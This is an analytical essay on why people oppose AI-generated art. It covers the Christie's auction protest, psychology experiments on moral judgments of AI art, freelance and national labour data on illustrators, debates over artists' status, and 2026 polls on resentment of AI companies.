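The objection reached a wide public in early 2025, when the auction house Christie's held its first sale devoted to AI art. Christie's promised on the sale's web page, *Augmented Intelligence* (2025), to explore "human agency in the age of AI". On 8 February, twelve days before bidding opened, the open letter *Cancel the Christie's AI Art Auction* (2025) appeared online. The signatories wrote that AI companies "exploit human artists, using their work without permission or payment" to build products that compete with them.

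The letter collected 6,566 signatures, 5,720 of them verified. Newspapers described the signatories as artists, and many are illustrators or concept artists, but the list also includes students, an architect and a deacon. The signatures show that the objection matters a great deal to thousands of people, most of them close to the art world, but not how common it is, because nobody counted the artists who saw the letter and didn't sign.

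Karla Ortiz, an artist suing several AI companies, said in Michigan Public's *Christie's AI art auction inspires protests* (2025) that by holding the sale Christie's "basically normalizes what I consider theft". Nicole Sales Giles, Christie's director of digital art, answered that AI learns from a whole set of images to create something new. "That's influence," she said. "Not theft."

Giles's comparison has some force. Painters have long studied other people's pictures without asking, and few people think a student who copies a Monet to learn owes anyone a fee. Ortiz's side can reply that the student is one person learning over years, while the company copies images in bulk to build a product to sell. How much this difference matters depends on what one thinks is wrong with taking the work. If the wrong is the harm to the artist's income, training is harmless until generated pictures start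 to replace paid work. If the wrong is using the work without the artist's agreement, training is wrong even if the artist never loses a commission.

The signatories also made a factual claim, that "many" of the works came from models trained on unlicensed images. Ed Newton-Rex, a signatory who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that presses AI companies to obtain their data fairly, put the number at nine or more, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Artists Sign Open Letter Protesting Christie's Upcoming All-A.I. Art Auction*. Nine would be about a quarter of the 34 lots.

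The objection doesn't apply to some of the others. Refik Anadol made *ISS Dreams* with 1.2 million pictures taken from the International Space Station, which NASA has released to the public. The oldest lot was a 1966 drawing that Charles Csuri made with a mathematical function. *Cancel culture strikes Christie's auction of AI art* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, complained that the signatories named no artist or work, and that several of the artists seemed to build their own models. A reader replied that "building your own model" often means adding a small module to a large existing one, which may itself have been trained on unlicensed work.

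Newton-Rex's proposal followed from the consent objection. He suggested that Christie's withdraw only the works whose models were verifiably trained on unfair sources, and he did not blame the artists, who in his view were only using products on the market. The letter's signatories asked Christie's to cancel everything. Some of them may have thought, like Ortiz, that any such sale makes the practice respectable, and others may have disliked AI art however the models were trained, but their signatures alone don't show which reason each had.

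Mat Dryhurst, whose work with Holly Herndon was in the sale, resented that a debate about companies and state policy had focused on individual artists. Giles said the training of commercial models was outside the auction house's remit. But if the artists, the auction house and the buyers all say the companies are responsible, a protester has few other places to apply pressure.

The auction went ahead and brought in $728,784. Brady (2025), in *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*, reports that 28 of the 34 lots sold and calls the total "middling". The total includes buyers' fees, but the low estimate of $600,000 does not. All the individual prices Brady gives become round numbers when a 26% fee is removed (Anadol's $277,200 becomes $220,000), and on that basis the bids came to about $578,000, slightly under the low estimate.

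Anadol's work alone brought in 38% of the money, so the biggest spender bought a piece the consent objection doesn't apply to. Christie's also announced that 48% of the bidders were millennials or Generation Z. This is compatible with Pew's finding that young adults object most to an AI-made painting, since a few hundred bidders at an AI art auction aren't typical of their generation.

### What people think once they know how it works

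Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, found that people consider AI art less ethical once they understand how a generator learns, although Giles's defence ought to work best on them. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, Bara describes three experiments, each with 100 participants.

For the first study, Bara and colleagues used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to generate 20 landscapes and 20 portraits in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. All participants saw the pictures, and half also read a short text explaining how such a generator learns from captioned art images and responds to prompts that name an artist, a style or a subject. Participants rated how acceptable it was to use AI to make such art, to earn money or prestige from it, and to call it conventional art.

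People who had read the description of the process found the pictures less morally acceptable than people who had not, especially when someone stood to gain money or acclaim. Both groups evidently knew that AI had made the pictures, since everyone answered questions about the use of AI, so the difference must come from the description.

That neutral description contained nothing about consent, copyright or payment, and it closely resembles Giles's own account of AI learning from a set of images to create something new. Some readers may still have wondered whether the artists had agreed. Others may have reacted to how little the user has to do, or to the idea of typing a painter's name to get the painter's style. The result for money and prestige fits an objection to profiting from other people's work, but it fits equally well with a feeling that a person who typed a sentence hasn't earned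 a prize. So the experiment supports the consent objection only indirectly.

Bara's second experiment tested whether success would make the art more acceptable. People often take their cue from experts and prizes, so the researchers told participants that galleries had shown some of the AI art, or that buyers or critics had rewarded it. This did not improve the moral ratings of people who knew how the pictures were made. With only 100 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a small improvement. The information might also have backfired with some people, because a successful sale is the kind of gain that participants in the first experiment found least acceptable.

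The third experiment tested for gut reactions to AI art. Participants saw Impressionist paintings, some by people and some by AI, together with a category ("AI art" or "human art") and a word such as "good" or "bad". They had to press a button quickly if everything matched and hold back if it didn't. Someone who automatically connects AI art with badness should do better when "AI art" appears with "bad". The researchers found no strong automatic association in either direction.

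Bara concludes that people have no knee-jerk reaction to AI art and learn their moral resistance over time. The experiments didn't follow participants over time, so they support a narrower claim. In a single session, a short explanation produced disapproval, and people who had read no explanation showed no automatic dislike. The task could have missed a real dislike in that second group if they weren't sure which paintings were AI-made. In *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, a conference abstract on an earlier version of the research, Bara, Ramsey and Cross report that people recognised the human-made paintings better than the AI ones.

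Accounts differ on whether the explanation also changed how much people liked the pictures. Bara wrote in Scientific American that their aesthetic appeal stayed the same. But the abstract of *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, the research paper on the same three experiments, lists lower aesthetic appeal among the results, as does the conference abstract. All three accounts report that moral acceptability fell. If appeal stayed the same, people can disapprove of how a picture was made and still enjoy it. If appeal fell, moral disapproval may explain part of the label effect on liking.

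### Opposition that proof of benefit would not change

Bara's participants became less accepting when they learned a fact, but some opponents of AI say evidence that it does good would not make them more accepting. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht and their colleagues, examines this and now includes four studies, up from two.

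In the first study, the researchers measured moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Journalists wrote about AI in moral terms at least as often as they did about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, two technologies with a long history of moral opposition. The largest increases in moral language came after the launches of ChatGPT and DALL-E. The headlines show how journalists framed AI and when that framing spread, but not how many readers agreed.

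The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use outright, so opponents were always a minority. Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of moral conviction:

- They would keep their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial, which makes their opposition consequence-insensitive.
- They objected to a little of it as they would to a lot.
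- They thought it wrong everywhere and for everyone, whatever the local custom.

An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most people who opposed AI-generated art disregarded its possible risks and benefits, as did most opponents of AI companions and of AI in legal decisions.

Most opponents of a use of AI can still be a small part of the public. If just over half of opponents are immovable, they make up about 22% of everyone when 44% of people oppose the use, and about 3% when 6% do. Pew's 49% who would like a painting less if AI had made it must therefore include many people with milder feelings, unless the two surveys reached very different populations. Inzlicht stresses the same point in introducing Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, describing the moralisers as a minority, however loud they are and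 however much coverage they get.

People often overestimate how firmly they will stick to their objections, so the researchers checked the survey answers against behaviour. They invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose moralisation score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

Someone acting on principle would be expected to give up a benefit, and the long delay rules out that people were just sticking to an answer they had given a few minutes before. But someone with no moral objection would also avoid AI if they thought it graded badly. The task also did not involve art, and a person may refuse to use a chatbot but still buy an AI-generated poster, or the reverse.

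### One attitude or many

The researchers also found that a single underlying score, called a latent factor, described attitudes to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions better than a separate score for each. People who objected strongly to one tended to object strongly to the others. This would be surprising if each objection rested on its own practical worry, because a bad legal ruling and an AI-generated landscape picture do very different kinds of harm.

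*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found much more varied judgments. The researchers asked 589 Americans to judge a selection from 100 uses of AI, and the average verdicts ran from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Five qualities predicted these verdicts very accurately: whether a use seemed risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it seemed to reduce accountability. Two of the five, risk and benefit, concern consequences, which the opponents in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* mostly said they would disregard.

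Both results can be true. Suppose Ana rates AI art 3 out of 7 and AI legal advice 1, while Ben rates them 6 and 4. Ana's ratings are both three points below Ben's, which a general attitude to AI would explain. Both rate art two points above legal advice, which only something about the uses can explain. A latent factor captures the gap between Ana and Ben, while Eriksson and colleagues' five qualities mostly capture the gap between art and legal advice.

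Their study is also limited as evidence about art, because none of its ten groups of uses, which range from relationships to critical infrastructure, is for art. Participants ticked the five qualities before they rated how acceptable a use was, so some may have chosen ratings to fit their ticks. Most people in such a sample are not firm opponents, so risks and benefits could guide the majority without moving the minority who are.

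### Reasons added afterwards

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, opponents object to AI across very different uses, and most say that proof of benefit wouldn't change their minds. Yet they usually give practical reasons for their opposition. In a summary reprinted by the blog Marginal Revolution, the researchers write that when someone's reasons against AI fall apart one after another, "you're probably not watching someone think." The findings suggest that the feeling against AI may come first, and that people add complaints about lost jobs or company profits later because these sound more respectable.

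For AI art, this goes further than the evidence. The survey question asks opponents to imagine that AI is safe and beneficial, but an artist who objects to training without consent can accept all of that and still object. Similarly, if a neighbour takes your car without asking and returns it washed and with a full tank, you may well have gained, but you can still say they had no right to take it. You would probably say the same whether the trip was short or long, and expect the rule to hold in other countries. An ordinary belief about consent would therefore produce all three signs of moral conviction that the researchers measured, without being irrational or invented afterwards.

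A single latent factor doesn't show that the feeling came first, either. An earlier abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* presents it as support for that idea, but the factor describes how the same people's answers correlate, not the order in which they formed their views. A shared reason could also explain the correlation. Companies train chatbots on writers' work much as they train image generators on painters' work, and often the same companies sell both, so someone angry about the practice or the companies would object to both products.

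People may also give practical reasons because they expect those reasons to persuade. An illustrator who thinks training is theft might talk about rent with someone who doesn't share that view. The worry about rent would be sincere but secondary to the moral objection.

The consent objection can't explain everything in the survey. It applies much more clearly to a generated painting than to an AI romantic companion, where people more likely worry about loneliness or deception. If consent were the main reason people dislike AI art, their opinions about art should be somewhat separate from their opinions about companions. But a single score fits both well, which suggests that many opponents also have a broader aversion to AI.

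In her later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that opposing AI on principle, regardless of consequences, could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI. Inzlicht is more impatient. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, he calls AI "normal technology" and complains that clever people lose their minds when anyone praises it. His impatience may affect which explanation of the data seems natural, though it doesn't affect the data themselves.

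### Learned objections and fixed ones

Bara describes an objection that people learn, and Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues describe one that hardly changes. Both accounts could be right. If firm opponents are a minority, an average over 100 ordinary people would show little automatic dislike even if a fifth of them felt it strongly. People can also learn an objection and then hold on to it. The surges in moral language after the launches of DALL-E and ChatGPT suggest that many people first encountered the moral case against AI then, and someone who accepted it in 2022 could easily have become unwilling to change their mind by 2025.

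The two studies also concern different facts. Bara's participants reacted to information about how the pictures were made, while the survey asked about AI's possible benefits. A person who cares about how artists are treated should respond to the first kind of information but not the second. The result of Bara's second experiment is what one would expect of such people, since learning that the art was successful gave them no reason to think better of how it was made.

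Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same picture and varying the account of how the generator was trained. One group would read that the developer copied the training images without asking, another that every artist agreed, a third that the developer paid the artists without asking them, and a fourth that the artists both agreed and were paid. Opponents who object to the lack of consent should soften in the groups where the artists agreed, and those who object to the lack of payment should soften where the developer paid. Opponents with a general aversion to AI should answer much the same in all four groups. The experiment is realistic, since generators such as CommonCanvas are already trained only on openly licensed images.

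## Job losses among artists as a reason for opposition

A generator trained only on openly licensed pictures would meet the objection about consent, but illustrators could still lose commissions to it. Lost work is therefore a separate reason to oppose AI art. It explains the public's opposition only if artists lose work or pay to AI, audiences believe this, and the belief turns them against the pictures. The explanation would fail if, for example, illustrators lost commissions without anyone else noticing, or if people felt sorry for illustrators but disliked AI pictures because they seem empty.

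### What artists report

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professional visual artists, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattooists, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI, 85% never used it in their work, and 61% reported disruption to their employment or business.

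Fewer respondents reported lost income than lost opportunities or security. While 90% said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn and 75% said it had made their jobs or client base less secure, 54% said it had reduced their income, and 43% were neutral. Income may take longer to fall, since an illustrator who gets fewer enquiries may still be finishing last year's commissions. Some respondents may also blame AI for losses with other causes, because clients who stop calling rarely explain why.

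Artists can also be worse off even if they keep their jobs. A third of the respondents said clients or employers now expected work faster, and 57% said they had less power to negotiate. A few had gained, including an illustrator and printer who said the spread of AI pictures had "just brought me more customers".

Jiang and colleagues warn that their sample may lean towards people with strong complaints. They recruited mostly through social media and the first author's contacts, and they told people the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace. The first author is a professional illustrator.

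A survey that defined artists more broadly found much more disagreement. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 459 self-identified artists, some from a commercial survey panel. About 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, 45% that they are a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both statements. So 40% saw only a threat, 23% saw only a benefit, and 15% agreed with neither.

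Among the 252 practising artists in the United States in this survey, 29.7% of those who had used AI art models saw both a threat and a benefit, compared with 10.9% of those who had not (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025, *When Algorithms Meet Artists*). Using the tools may have shown artists their benefits, or artists who already saw benefits may have been more willing to try them.

The two surveys' results differ partly because they reached different kinds of artists. The 252 American artists included 108 painters and 49 photographers but only 19 designers and 6 illustrators. Image generators compete more directly with illustrators who draw book covers to order than with painters who sell canvases. Opinion may also have hardened in the year or more between the surveys. In addition, it is easier to dislike something than to deny that it is a positive development for art.

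### Freelance jobs and image sites

Data from freelance platforms support illustrators' and designers' concerns about losing work, though the size of the effect varies a lot. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an analysis of 1.4 million job listings on a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. After image generators such as Midjourney appeared, demand for graphic designers and 3D modellers fell by 17%.

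Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports a much smaller effect. Freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new tools came out in 2022. These figures cover many occupations besides design and measure contracts won rather than jobs advertised. If some freelancers leave when work declines, those who remain can keep most of their contracts even as listings fall sharply.

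Experienced freelancers lost more than less experienced ones, according to Brookings. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) suggest a reason in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. They found that after ChatGPT's release, clients on the freelance platform Upwork gave less weight to workers' skills and backgrounds and more to price in the job categories most exposed to AI. Their data cover nearly 50,000 freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If the same is true of illustration, experienced illustrators would lose the extra pay that a good portfolio used to bring, even if the number of commissions stayed the same.

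The most detailed evidence on pictures comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site where people post drawings in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). In October 2022 an image generator called NovelAI, built for this style, went on sale. A month later, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics, because the generator could not easily keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used comic artists as a comparison group for illustrators who did not use AI:

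Effect of the launch = change in illustrators' uploads − change in comic artists' uploads

If illustrators' uploads fell by 16% after the launch and comic artists' uploads fell by 6%, perhaps because fewer people were visiting the site, the estimated effect of the launch would be −16 − (−6) = −10 percentage points. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changes both groups' uploads equally. It would understate the harm if AI also discouraged some comic artists.

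Kim and colleagues estimated that the launch reduced illustrators' uploads by 10.1%, and by 14.3% among those who linked to websites where they earned money, such as paid subscription sites. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators started using AI, so newcomers probably made most of the competing pictures.

On Pixiv, uploads and bookmarks fell more for drawings of characters from franchises with the most AI pictures, as one would expect from direct competition. This makes it less likely that artists posted less only out of protest or fear, without losing any customers. The study doesn't measure income. Pixiv illustrators turn attention into subscriptions and commissions, so fewer bookmarks probably mean less money eventually, but it isn't clear how much less.

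Protest is harder to rule out on DeviantArt, another art site. In November 2022 it launched an image generator and made its users' pictures available for AI training by default. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin found that digital artists who did not use AI then published 21% fewer works, in contrast to artists who make physical crafts. The generator and the training rule arrived on the same day, so some artists may have been avoiding competition and others keeping their work out of the training data.

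### National figures on pay and hours

National figures for the United States look much less alarming. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, compared artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, using federal data from 2017 to 2024. Exposure means the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with. Composers and music directors score about 0.70, animators and special effects artists 0.54, and dancers 0.04.

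Earnings in occupations more exposed to AI did not fall relative to the others. In some of Makridis's estimates, employment in the exposed occupations grew slightly more slowly in 2023. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, his post for Gallup, uses a Census Bureau survey of households and reports that hours in exposed occupations rose from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024. Gallup's own data show that about one in four artists use AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall.

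That is far from the 85% of Jiang and colleagues' respondents who never use it. "Artists" in national statistics include producers, directors and composers. They may use a chatbot to plan a project or write to a client, and they don't see it as a rival the way an illustrator sees an image generator.

Several things could hide losses among illustrators in these national figures:

- The exposure score describes language models, while illustrators compete mainly with image generators. Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* carries Makridis's own warning that the score is not a rate of automation.
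- The comparison sets some artists against others, so a loss that hit all of them equally would not show up.
- An illustrator who becomes a teacher no longer counts as an artist, so the average for those who remain can hold steady while people leave.
- Longer hours can be bad news. Makridis found that the exposed group's earnings rose modestly in 2023 and that the gain partly faded in 2024, while hours stayed up. Some artists may have been working longer for about the same money.

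A survey of American artists by the research organisation NORC found that half are self-employed in their main job and that the median income from that job is $15,000. The household survey includes self-employed people, but the government's occupational wage statistics mostly don't, so a lost commission is more likely to show up in data from Upwork than in payroll figures.

In *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Makridis cautions that his research covers the early days of generative AI and that the technology's effects may change. Generators have improved a great deal since 2024. The freelance and national figures are compatible if AI has taken work from illustrators and designers in particular, while the arts as a whole, which include actors and orchestras, have changed little so far.

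### Whether audiences worry about artists

The European Commission's survey found that many people outside the profession believe artists are at risk. It is less clear whether this worry affects how they respond to a picture.

Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) tested whether seeing an AI-labelled picture makes people think more about the threat from AI in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*. Of three groups drawn from 470 Americans, one saw a picture labelled as the work of a human artist, another saw one labelled as AI-made, and the third saw no picture. All the pictures came from Midjourney. Everyone then rated, out of 7, how far they saw AI as a practical threat, for example through job losses, and how they felt about careers in art, with statements such as "A person who wants to become an artist should go for it."

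| Mean rating out of 7 | Human label | AI label | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of the picture | 4.93 | 4.32 | not asked |
| AI as a practical threat | 4.50 | 4.59 | 4.55 |
| Favourable view of art careers | 5.89 | 5.63 | 5.47 |

The AI label lowered appreciation by 0.61 points (d = 0.47), a medium effect, but did not change how threatening people found AI. People who saw a picture they thought a human had made were more positive about art careers than people who saw no picture, which the researchers had not predicted. The AI group's view of art careers did not differ reliably from that of either other group.

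The AI label did not lower appreciation by making people more worried about jobs, but it could have reminded them of a worry they already had. In the AI-label group, people who saw AI as more of a threat liked the picture less (a correlation of about −0.25), while the human-label group showed no such link. This pattern would appear if concern about jobs spoiled people's enjoyment of AI art, but a general dislike of AI would also produce it. The correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in liking. People also answered the questions about threat after seeing the picture, and Malecki and colleagues suggest that enjoying it may have made AI seem less threatening.

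Worry about jobs may add to the label effect but can't have created it, because the effect is older than the generators that now compete with illustrators.

### When a company says why it used AI

If people object to AI pictures because of lost work, a company's reason for using AI should matter.

*The Impact of Generative AI Images on Consumer Attitudes in Advertising* (2025) reports three experiments with Chinese consumers. In the last one, 209 people, 94% of them women, saw an advertisement with a banner explaining the choice of image. Three groups read that the company had used AI-generated images, with cost efficiency, privacy protection or visual appeal given as the reason. A fourth group read "Real images were used, with the subject's approval."

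People who read about privacy rated the advertisement much like those who saw the human-made image. People who read about saving money trusted it less than either of those groups, and were less willing to buy than those who saw the human-made image. But the groups did not reliably differ in how much they liked the advertisement. Each group had only 52 or 53 people, so the experiment could have missed a small penalty for privacy or visual appeal.

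Trust fell when companies gave cost efficiency as their reason for using AI, but not when they gave privacy. The fall could reflect objections to lost work, since "cost efficiency" usually means not paying somebody. But a company that uses AI to protect privacy doesn't pay a photographer or a model either, so if viewers objected to the lost work itself, both reasons should have lowered trust. Perhaps they accept the loss when it serves a good purpose and resent it when the company keeps the money.

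The researchers' simpler explanation is that people expect to get what they pay for. The experiment used advertisements for cosmetic treatments, and a clinic that saves money on its pictures might also save money on its treatments. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had thought about photographers. The banner for the human-made image also mentioned the subject's approval, which may have raised trust for reasons unrelated to AI.

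The same paper cites a 2024 study by Brüns and Meißner that addresses replacement more directly. People reacted badly when a brand used generative AI, but less badly when the brand presented it as adding to human effort instead of replacing it. Brüns and Meißner attribute the bad reactions to a loss of authenticity. The result would also fit sympathy for the human makers, since either concern would lead people to prefer AI that assists humans.

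### When buyers know that a person will be paid

Another way to test the labour explanation is to see whether buyers help a human maker when they can. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did this with small computer games. People designed some of the games by instructing an AI coding agent, and AI designed others on its own. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game instead of a plain black-and-white version. The computer then drew a random price, and they paid it only if it was below their maximum. Buyers had a reason to answer honestly, because their answer decided whether they bought but not what they paid.

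In one of the studies, researchers split 549 buyers into three groups. They told the first group nothing about who had designed each game. They told the second group who had designed it, and that a human designer would receive the amount the buyer stated. They also told the third group who had designed it, but said that the buyer's answer would not affect the designer's pay.

Neither message made buyers value the human-designed games more relative to the AI-designed ones. Across the studies, people offered 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games when they did not know the source and 6.0 cents more when they did, and this 0.8-cent change was well within what chance could produce. They correctly recalled who had designed 93% of the games, so they had noticed the information.

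Buyers could have been generous to a designer at little cost to themselves. Suppose a buyer thinks a game is worth 40 cents but states 50, and every price is equally likely. The designer gets ten cents more. The buyer loses money only if the price falls between 40 and 50 cents, which happens one time in ten, and then overpays by about five cents. Giving the designer ten cents costs the buyer half a cent on average. Few buyers probably worked this out, but anyone who wanted to reward a person could have named a higher figure.

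The experiment is evidence against the idea that people will pay extra to support human makers, but it is limited evidence about art. The human designers had also used AI, so buyers may not have seen their games as fully human work. A one-minute game probably matters less to people than a painting on their wall. Nobody in the experiment lost a job, so buyers had no displaced worker to consider.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an image marketplace before and after it admitted AI images, which sellers had to label as AI-made. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that sales rose and human creators were squeezed out. The label evidently did not deter enough customers to keep sales from rising. But people shopping for stock images may care less about who made them than people choosing art for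 its own sake.

Viewers in these experiments were never told that a particular illustrator had lost a commission to the picture, or that an artist had agreed to its use and been paid. A direct test would show three groups the same AI-made book cover. One group would read that the publisher had dropped its usual illustrator to save the fee, another that the publisher could never have afforded a cover artist, and a third that the illustrator had agreed to the use of AI and received the full fee. If sympathy for artists drives the objection, the first group should object most and the third least. Viewers who object only because no human made the cover should respond the same way in all three groups.

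### Whether artists are protecting their status

Some defenders of AI art think that artists are mainly guarding their position. In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) call public criticism of people who use AI "AI shaming" and argue that it serves to control who counts as a member of the profession. In their view, artists base their identity on years of practice, so a tool that skips the practice threatens their standing, and accusing someone of using it is a way to expel them. Woodbridge has an interest in the question because he runs a studio that uses these tools.

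Malecki and colleagues cite sociological research that gives the argument some support. It suggests that an occupation loses standing once outsiders or machines can do the task that defines it. Doctors have licences to keep outsiders away, but anyone can call themselves an artist, so artists have to rely on reputation instead. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that being caught with AI art is "a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors will blacklist the person. Some conventions ban AI work from the areas where artists sell.

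Artists can reply that a freelancer's status and income are nearly inseparable. Illustrators get commissions through a reputation for skill, so they soon lose income if that reputation suffers. The people enforcing the ban are also often customers. Artists in the survey said that clients discouraged AI because they worried about copyright, quality and their own reputations. Enforcement also hurts artists, some of whom now record themselves at work in case someone accuses them of using AI.

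The artists in Lovato and colleagues' survey don't seem intent on keeping amateurs out of their profession. About 41% agreed that the artists whose work is represented in an AI picture should own it, but 39% agreed that the person who used the model should. Half said they needed no payment for the use of their work in training, though they cared who profited from it.

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein suggest why the public may still see artists as defending their status. They compared the 252 artists' answers with news articles, podcasts, legal filings and research papers from 2013 to 2025. Dozens of positions on ownership and usefulness fell into a single topic in the public discussion, a debate about whether AI art is authentic. One artist, for example, wanted a tax on companies that use AI art trained on other people's work, which is a practical proposal about money. Readers who mostly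 see the authenticity debate might conclude that artists care mainly about who deserves to be called an artist.

Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence that creative professionals overrate their own work relative to AI's. They recruited 180 people from creative industries, who predicted that AI-designed games would sell for 17 cents less than their own. Buyers in fact offered more for the AI games. But the professionals changed their predictions in AI's favour as soon as they read its idea for a game, before playing it. People determined to defend their status regardless of the evidence would probably have taken longer to change their minds.

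Even if status explains part of what artists feel, it can't explain why the general public objects, since most people have no artistic career to protect. It also doesn't show that artists are wrong about losing work, since a selfish complaint can be true. The work also has value beyond the pay. Most of the designers in the game experiment were proud of their games, and many would have paid to make them. Those who had watched AI design a game made better games afterwards but took slightly less pride in them.

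## Anger at AI companies and billionaires

Most people have no career in art to protect, but nearly everyone uses the products of a few technology companies, and many resent those companies' owners. Some writers think this resentment turns the public against AI. If this is also true of AI art, people reject it because they resent the companies and billionaires who profit from it, and they would be less hostile to the same pictures from another source.

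Resentment of the people who own AI companies is easy to confuse with two other complaints, that the companies train on artists' work without consent and that generators take paid work from illustrators. Both complaints would apply just as much if a student with no money had built the generator. Resentment of the owners is about who gets rich and who decides. A fair test would change only the generator's owner and keep the picture, the training data and the illustrator's pay the same.

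The label effect existed before any company was making a fortune from generated pictures, so resentment can't be the whole explanation. But resentment could have added a good deal to the hostility since then.

### Who makes the argument

The journalist Jasmine Sun describes "AI populism" in jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), written days after two attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. She defines it as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted", which out-of-touch billionaires push on the public so they can lay people off and monitor them. Her examples range from campaigns against data centres to "AI witchhunts among creatives". She says AI populists don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful. If she is right, improving the quality of AI art won't win them over.

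Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, published *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (2026) after students booed a graduation speaker for praising AI. He agrees that people are angry at billionaires but doubts that they have formed a new worldview about AI. He thinks they see AI as an extension of an already unfair system, "the avatar of the ills of unrestrained capitalism". In the podcast interview *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes AI as the latest tool that bosses use to weaken workers.

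On Sun's account, people resent AI in particular, but on Merchant's they would also resent a studio that replaced its illustrators with some other cheap substitute. Merchant's account also gives them little reason to accept an image generator built by a charity if employers use it to cut pay.

In Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, Josh Marshall wonders how much of the hostility is "anti-oligarchic sentiment", by which he means resentment that a handful of people worth over $100 billion each are making decisions that will affect everyone. This complaint is about power as much as money, so a publicly controlled art generator might satisfy people who feel this way. Marshall warns that an explanation can make perfect sense and still have "at best a highly uncertain relationship to popular sentiment".

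Others are more certain. Ward's *What you hate about AI is the capitalism* (2026) quotes the writer Ted Chiang, who said that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) blames the backlash on decades of selfish behaviour by elites in English-speaking countries, and argues that people in China are more hopeful about AI because they trust their leaders to share the gains.

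Merchant has noticed a change in the protests that anger at companies explains less well. He writes in *On Refusing AI* that earlier protests concentrated on products and companies, while newer ones are "more categorical", with protesters asking whether people want AI in a given space at all. Someone who wants no AI in illustration would object to an image generator whoever owned it. But Merchant then asks whether people want a few tech giants spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so he still thinks the companies matter.

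### What the 2026 polls asked

The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to the 40% recorded in 2023 (Gallup, 2026). In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters taken between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% a positive one (Angelo, 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*).

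Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports a May Economist/YouGov poll in which over 70% thought so, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll published in October in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. People who want AI to slow down may be worried about companies, jobs, or losing control of AI.

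Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. Only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, so many of those who expect job losses expect them to affect other people.

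Richer people in the Quinnipiac poll were more excited about AI, as one would expect if people think it mainly benefits the rich. In households with incomes above $200,000, 52% were very or somewhat excited about it, compared with 29% in households with incomes below $50,000. Levels of concern were similar, with 76% of the richer group and 79% of the poorer one very or somewhat concerned. Income seems to affect how much people hope to gain from AI more than how much they fear it.

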